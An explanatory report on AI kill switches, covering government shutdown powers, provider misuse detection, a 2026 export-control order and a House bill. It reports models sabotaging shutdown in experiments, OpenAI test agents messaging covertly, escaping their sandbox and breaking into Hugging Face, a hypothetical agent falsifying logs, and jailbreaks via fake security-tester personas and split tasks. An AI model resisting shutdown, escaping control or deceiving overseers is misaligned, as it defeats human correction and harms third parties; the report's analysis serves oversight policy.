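# AI kill switches and the prevention of criminal and state misuse

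## What a kill switch is, and the three purposes it is meant to serve

A kill switch for artificial intelligence (AI) is a means of stopping an AI system on command. The term covers both the technical ability to stop a system and the legal power to order someone to stop it. In 2026, lawmakers proposed such powers in a US House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act and in an amendment to a British cyber security bill. Supporters want to stop criminals who use AI, hostile states that use it, and AI systems that have escaped their operators' control. Critics answer that governments can already stop the criminals and the states by other means.

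Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies can turn off individual servers, but that no single switch stops the strongest systems because they run across many machines at once. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a British guide for businesses, counts any technical means of preventing access as a kill switch. Its simplest example is disconnecting a user from the data centre where the model runs. By that definition, a kill switch can range from closing one account to withdrawing a model worldwide. Some proposed designs use chips that stop working unless they hold a current permit.

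### Ability and authority

Anyone who sees a rider fall on an escalator has both the ability and the authority to press the stop button. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) contrasts this easy case with the hard case of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, using tools such as a browser or a company's files, whereas a chatbot only answers. The developer of the model, the firm that deploys the agent and the operator of the machines it runs on can each stop only part of it. Perez also finds no American legal instrument written for AI that gives an official the power to halt a running system.

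Governments have had to improvise with existing powers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a letter that the US Commerce Department sent to the American AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Using its export control authority, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

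The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the means of stopping their models, and a separate provision would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those means. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) notes that no rule required the companies to keep any such means at the time of the bill.

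### How a model runs, and where

A trained model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. It does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable processors, called AI chips, and gives it a question or a task. Running a model in this way is called inference. Most inference happens in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of chips together with their power supply, cooling and network cables. A provider is a company that runs a model in a data centre and lets customers use it over the internet. Customers send and receive text but never get a copy of the weights.

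An agent also needs a separate, conventional program to carry out the model's requests. Perez points out that a model told to send an email produces only a request, and the program, which holds the password to the email account, sends the email. So a person who cannot access the weights may still be able to stop an agent's actions by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection.

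Model weights can be copied like any other file, and a copy still works after the original is gone. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. A model could therefore run at many more sites than could have trained it, and those sites are smaller and harder to spot, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on why US authorities could not quickly cut the power to a runaway system.

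Who can stop a model depends mostly on where it runs, and for this purpose there are four places.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who controls the chips | Whom a government could order to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service | The provider | The provider, or a cloud company it rents from | The provider |
| A private deployment | A customer, under licence from the developer | The customer, or the data centre it rents from | The customer or the data centre |
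| An open-weight copy | Anyone who has downloaded it | The user, or a company that rents out machines | The user, once found, or the rental company |
| A foreign state's own facility | The state | The state | Nobody within its jurisdiction |

The private deployment is the least familiar of these. Colgan and colleagues illustrate it with an invented mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. The developer could in principle build in a remote off-switch, but NEPIC notes that this would need a connection to the customer's device and would work only if the customer did not disable it.

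Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer, who does not even have a licence-holder's address and cannot recall the copies. A foreign state may also run an open-weight model, or one it has built or stolen. Its facility differs from others because the state controls the building, the chips and the local police.

### Criminals

Supporters of kill switches tend not to distinguish between the purposes. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to restrict the most powerful AI, describes an engineer who sees the company's newest model helping criminals "or worse" acting in ways its developer never intended, and offers the same remedy for both. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill for models that go rogue and for models with "insufficient guardrails",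 which could cover almost any misuse. The cases differ in who wants the system to keep running and whom a government could order to stop it.

A criminal who uses a model to break into computers or run a fraud wants it to keep working, but hardly anyone else in the chain does. If the criminal uses a provider's service, the provider loses only one customer's fees by cutting off access and has its reputation to protect, so it will often act before any official orders it to. If it hesitates, officials know which company to contact. If the criminal runs an open-weight copy instead, the criminal is also the operator, and officials have to find that person and the machine to enforce an order to stop.

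### States

States need finer handling, because "state misuse" covers three situations with different people at the off-switch.

In the mildest case, a foreign state is a provider's customer. An intelligence service opens accounts, perhaps through a front company, and uses the model like any other customer. The state wants the service to continue, but the provider controls it and answers to its own government. The June letter to Anthropic used this control, though very broadly. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and according to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

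A foreign state that runs its own AI models controls everything they need to operate. It wants them on, it employs the people who could turn them off, and no American or British statute binds it. Another government cannot order such a state to shut its models down, but it can bargain with the state, threaten it or attack the facility where the models run.

The government that holds the switch may also use AI for harmful ends, and it would then be responsible for stopping a system it wants to keep running. This is plausible because governments are large users of the same models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) cites the Pentagon's statement that the US military is fast becoming an "AI-first fighting force". A government may also misuse the switch by cutting off a company it dislikes or a country it wants to pressure. Allies have noticed this risk, and NEPIC's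 guide tells British firms that the June order cut them off without warning and treats dependence on American models as a risk to national security. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Perez writes that Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

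### Runaway systems

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to restrain it. In this case there may be no person who wants the system to keep running, although Colgan and colleagues allow that a developer might hold back from stopping it for commercial or legal reasons. The resistance may come from the system itself. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were contrived, and Perez also cites a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. The results show that such behaviour can occur but give little evidence of how often it does.

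The incident that made kill switches a political issue began as a routine test. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, and many were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

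The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another, but they had found that they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 8 July they used a flaw in that service to reach the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into parts of its production systems. Perez, drawing on an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack.

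OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, which they did without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July. The company then began stopping the test runs, linked them to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI ran the test itself and could have ended it on any day. Its August technical report describes an earlier alert, on 27 June, which staff traced to the same kind of test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

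In April, Fox Business asked President Trump about safeguards or a kill switch for AI, and he said "there should be" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). After July, supporters of the idea had a real case to cite. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu cited the break-in as a reason for urgency.

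### The redundancy objection

Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure because the latter two "have owners who can be ordered to act". In a case of misuse, a person, firm or state has chosen to keep the system running and could choose to stop it, though a fraudster or a foreign ministry may ignore an order to do so. A runaway system may also have a legal owner, but the owner's decisions no longer determine what it does. In the white paper's illustration, a firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while feeding the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring detects nothing wrong.

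The redundancy objection holds that a government may need no new switch to deal with misuse if a person or state is always responsible for it. The objection does not cover runaway systems. A model needs chips to run, and those chips have a physical location. If they belong to a provider, the provider can close the misuser's account as soon as someone gives it good reason, and the June episode showed that one letter can get a model withdrawn from every user worldwide. If the misuser runs a private copy in a country with a working police force, officers can arrest them and seize the machines, since breaking into computers and defrauding people were crimes before AI. American policy already relies on criminal law in this way. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

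The remaining case is a hostile state, or a gang that one shelters. Their models still need a building with electricity and cables, and a government facing a grave enough threat can disable that building. So every misuser depends on a provider, is within reach of the police, or relies on a physical site that a government can disable, and many are exposed in more than one of these ways. A standing emergency power would add little against them and would give its holder a new tool to abuse.

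Supporters reply that all of this takes time and requires a known target. ControlAI warns that reaching the right people at another company and persuading them to shut a system down could take hours, days or longer. Supporters can also point out that model weights can be copied to other machines. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system is relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres but much harder once it has spread across personal computers.

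## How providers detect and cut off misuse on their own services

The objection that AI kill switches are redundant relies largely on the provider's ability to cut off misuse itself. A provider can cut off a customer immediately, but this only helps if it notices the misuse early enough.

Most of the evidence comes from providers' own reports on misuse they have found. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to romance fraud. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, which are good evidence of what a provider can catch but can't be used to estimate how much it misses.

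### From sign-up to suspension

Providers first check customers at sign-up. The check takes seconds and relies on information the customer supplies or reveals, such as an email address, a payment card and the connection's network address. Anthropic does not serve users in China, Russia or Iran. When its systems detect signs that an account is operating from one of those countries, or that someone is reselling access, Anthropic can require proof of identity and bans accounts that fail to provide it. In early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts a customer could link to one device or card, according to the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart.

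These checks stop careless users more reliably than determined ones. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, whose owners reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Resellers work on a much larger scale, opening accounts in bulk under false identities and selling access to them. Anthropic found that people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had used two pools of such accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

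Once a customer has access, the next control is refusal. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that scan the text and block harmful content. Refusal takes effect before the customer gets an answer and requires no information beyond the conversation, but it can miss a harmful purpose that the conversation doesn't reveal. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. A weapons cell in northern Yemen had many of its requests blocked but got others through by hiding their purpose and splitting the work across sessions. The cell used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

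In some cases no single exchange looks wrong. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of any role-play app. A Russian procurement manager evading European trade controls made ordinary requests for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

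Automated monitoring looks for patterns across many requests and accounts, and is meant to catch misuse that refusal cannot. It works more slowly than refusal because it needs stored records and enough activity for a pattern to form. It also produces leads that machines cannot evaluate. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

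Human investigators then have to sort the leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, then works out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators followed up and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. In the Central African case the lead came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Such investigations need context from outside the service and can take days or weeks.

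Suspension is almost instant and requires much less proof than a prosecution. The provider needs to know which accounts have broken its rules. Anthropic banned an account that was drafting specifications for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon even though it could not say who was behind the account. For another study, Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Google also disables malicious accounts on Gemini, its own family of models. Providers try to keep the same people from returning. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a fraud network in Poipet, Cambodia, whose accounts OpenAI banned in 2026 while blocking new registrations.

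The low standard of proof makes mistakes easier. On 8 November 2026 many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that some were paying $200 a month. OpenAI's support staff told users how to appeal but did not explain the closures. Machine Heart recounts an earlier case in which OpenAI suspended a security researcher for "cyber abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

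Closing an attacker's account does not remove the attacker from a victim's network, so providers also send warnings. They can often identify the victims from the attacker's instructions to the model. Anthropic told victims, government authorities and industry partners about a series of data thefts that it linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters. It also gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps, which were built to deceive both companies' app store reviewers.

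The provider's last resort is to withdraw a model. It can do this without knowing who is misusing the model, but every customer loses access. Withdrawal may achieve little if the provider keeps other models available. One researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. When Anthropic retired that model for ordinary reasons, the researcher switched to another of its weaker models, Haiku 4.5.

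### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a single case in enough detail to trace how these controls were used. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

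The operators had built their attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. After a person entered a target, the system split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators posed as employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests.

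Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and required five to twenty minutes of the operator's time. People still chose the targets, when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

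The group's cover story worked until its persistent activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets and was collecting intelligence from them. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had given other teams lasting access, which banning accounts could not revoke.

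Ten days is quick for investigating a state espionage operation, but an attack whose stages take hours can get through many of them in that time. Anthropic has not published the campaign's start date, so the full delay was longer by an unknown amount. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company could see only activity that passed through Claude.

Less than a year later, Anthropic found the method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free attack software that reproduces much of the same machinery helped it spread. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe.

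### Vetted access

A provider can avoid having to detect and cut off some misuse by keeping its strongest cyber or biological capabilities off for ordinary customers. In a vetted-access programme, customers apply for such a capability, and the provider turns it on only after checking who they are and what they need it for.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it for defensive security work. The general public gets Fable, which has strict limits on cyber and biological requests. OpenAI opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals join by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. The programme's members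 get fewer refusals when doing security work, but they may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

The argument for vetting users in biology is that classifiers cannot reliably separate legitimate research from weapons work. Much research is dual-use, meaning that the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national programme, described the aims as largely therapeutic and told the model to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier allowed nearly all of this work because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate drug research. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The provider would need evidence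 about the account and the institution behind it, and at least basic records of use.

There is some evidence that such restrictions work. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That may be partly because few people had access to Mythos, or because some misuse went unnoticed. Stronger evidence comes from employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, who tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities and gave up. They continued their work with an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

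Vetting also makes approved users worth attacking. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. A state can also put forward applicants who are hard to turn down, since its scientists may hold genuine posts at real institutes. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting.

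### What a national switch would add

Suspension is far more precise than any national switch because it stops one customer, or one group of linked accounts, while everyone else can keep using the service. The June 2026 export-control order, by contrast, affected all of Anthropic's customers. A narrower order could name particular accounts, but in most cases the government would need the provider to identify them first.

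Officials cannot use a kill switch against misuse that nobody has detected. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic found the campaign through activity on its own service. An official with the power to shut Claude down would have had no reason to use it until Anthropic reported the campaign, and by then Anthropic was already closing accounts. Anthropic argues that providers increasingly see threats in real-world use that governments cannot. If so, governments would stop more misuse through better detection and faster reporting than through the power to switch models off.

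A general shutdown, unlike suspension, cuts off accounts that investigators have not yet found, but it would have been a disproportionate response to GTG-1002's campaign against 30 organisations. Shutting Claude down in mid-September 2025 would have denied it to the group for those ten days, but also to every other customer, including companies defending their own networks. Anthropic's investigators, who relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence, would have lost it too unless the order exempted them. The attackers could have moved to another model.

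If a provider learned of planned misuse that could kill large numbers of people, and it could not find all the accounts involved, it might reasonably stop the whole model. It could do so without a new law. A legal power to force a shutdown would make a difference only if the provider knew about the danger and refused to act, or acted too slowly.

### Where the provider's control runs out

Delay is the most obvious weakness. Some of the data thieves Anthropic investigated used one stolen developer password to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reported on an attack that took less than six hours. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a general shift to autonomous attacks. Investigations that take days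 will finish too late to stop such attacks, and an order that has to pass through a government department first would come even later, so only refusals and automatic blocks are fast enough.

Influence campaigns move more slowly, but providers can still be late to stop them. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) covers accounts that OpenAI banned in October. By then, the operators had boasted in internal reports that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that one had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The Russian accounts appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write those reports for their superiors, so losing it would have made reporting less convenient but left the campaigns largely intact.

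Banned users also come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans in May 2026 and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. Bans still hinder these users, who have to buy or build new accounts and may lose work in progress. Stolen access makes the problem worse because the account the provider sees belongs to an innocent customer.

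A ban at one company does not stop a user from turning to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. The developers of the chikungunya platform built it to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies in both cases, but that sharing depends on goodwill. A national power to order several providers at once to cut off a named group would help. Such a joint suspension order would be much narrower than a kill switch.

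Providers may also have commercial reasons to hold back. Identity checks put customers off, and a company that suspends people wrongly may lose them to a rival. The published cases do not show how often providers hold back, because a provider is unlikely to publicise misuse that it tolerated, but the large number of bans suggests that providers will give up some income. The clearest conflict is over privacy. Some business customers want a promise that the provider will keep no copy of what they send, known as zero data retention. Many have good reasons, such as protecting clients' secrets, but the promise leaves investigators with few records to examine. After Anthropic's bans, scientists using the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude through partners with such arrangements. A rule requiring providers to keep minimal records would address this problem more directly than a power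 to shut models down.

Most of these controls do not work on private deployments, because the developer normally sees no requests and has no account to suspend, though it can still withhold future versions. Users who start on a provider's service can also prepare to lose access. A China-based researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan as its default scenario, and connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Closing the Claude accounts did not affect the second model. The Yemeni weapons cell had likewise built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

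### Refusing the government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Providers sometimes worry about misuse by their own government. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military, including for classified work, on terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

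Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He also said that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because agencies can already buy data about Americans without a warrant and AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, and that the law and its own policies were enough to govern them. It also argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation, because elected leaders and military commanders answer for how the armed forces use their equipment.

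The Pentagon had a fair point about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic. But under "any lawful use", the government decides what is lawful, often in secret, and outsiders have little chance to object before the harm is done. A provider's refusal is one of the few checks that can come earlier.

In response to the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case.

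In the litigation, the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch for the models on the military's systems. If that is correct, a provider can refuse to agree to new terms with its government or to supply a new model, but it cannot stop a model already running on the military's own networks.

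## Government orders to shut down a model

A government that wants a provider to close an account or withdraw a model can start by asking. Providers already ban misusers on their own initiative, so an informal request backed by good evidence should usually be enough. The power to give orders matters more when the provider thinks officials are exaggerating the danger. That was the situation in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

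### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the dispute to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Requests worded in a particular way got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

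Accounts of what followed differ. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The letter arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday, and Anthropic withdrew both models within hours.

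If Sacks is right, the government issued the order after an informal request had failed. If Anthropic is right, officials issued it before they had properly shown the company their evidence. Either way, Anthropic obeyed the order almost at once, although it openly disagreed with it.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The exemption covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

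By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government early access to its most capable new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick linked the end of the restrictions to commitments from Anthropic in a letter seen by Reuters. So the order also gave officials leverage over how the company would release its next models.

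### What the order prevented and what it cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Those users could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. The loss was probably more serious for the security teams that were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had read Amazon's findings. She thought the testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI", and called the government's response an "own goal".

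The benefits are harder to identify. Anthropic had received no report of a jailbreak that led to harm. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on writing the exploit could do so, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. An attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could therefore have got the same help from another model that evening. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Sacks described the jailbreak as much more serious, saying it made a cyber weapon operable. But Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

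A more dangerous jailbreak could justify withdrawing a model from everyone. Once a working method is public, any customer might use it, and the provider cannot ban people who have not yet tried. Even then, the provider could first block the type of request involved and keep the rest of the service running. In June the dispute ended with such a fix, after both models had been unavailable for more than two weeks. An order to disable Fable's security functions until Anthropic had trained the new classifier might have provided the same protection with much less disruption.

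### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department can privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that new rules normally require. Officials had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

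Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the rules Commerce cited do not fit its order well. One rule concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

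It is also unclear whether a foreigner who uses Fable receives an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it.

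The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as people affiliated with Alibaba did when they trained Alibaba's models on Claude's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner finished software as an export of this kind, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that particular answers, such as those that would enable a cyber attack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would hardly justify barring every foreigner from all use of the model, unless Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such answers. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

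A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic had complied long before a judge could rule, and a company that depends on its government's goodwill will often do the same. In an emergency lasting days, a power of doubtful legality can therefore be as effective as a clearly legal one, but it is much less reliable against a company prepared to go to court on the first evening.

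### Proof of a gap, or proof that existing powers work

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, sees the episode as an argument for his bill. He objects that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly complains that the United States has no trusted process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies for those it finds.

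Officials at the Commerce Department saw less need for a new law. At a House committee hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme for testing models before release (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler replied that AI companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

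Kessler has the better case on speed, since a government that can get two models withdrawn within hours of a letter can easily stop an American provider. But the letter restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If providers become able to check, a similar letter would leave American customers connected, including any criminals among them. Export law is also poorly suited to stopping a runaway system that never leaves its developer's data centre. A statute could fill both gaps and provide the lesser remedies that Lieu and Rasser want.

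### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. House records. A draft from ten days earlier sets out the full scheme. The introduced version appears to have the same thresholds, reporting deadline, penalties and testing exemption, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates that system, or a product built on it, and offers it to others through a hosted or similar service. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Only a few large providers would meet these tests. A firm that runs a licensed model only for its own staff would not be covered, because it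 doesn't offer the model to anyone else, and neither would a criminal running a downloaded copy.

If the government applied the revenue test to each model separately, a company would have no duties for a model released in June 2026 until at least 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 when Commerce sent its letter. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this in the required yearly update of the definitions, or could treat a company's successive models as one technology.

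Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Secretary would make detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and would have to consider graduated measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

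Under the draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". This is narrower than Lieu's description of a power over models that pose "a catastrophic risk". The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

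A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting a model. This omission is serious because in June Anthropic took hours to switch the models off but more than two weeks to get permission to switch them back on.

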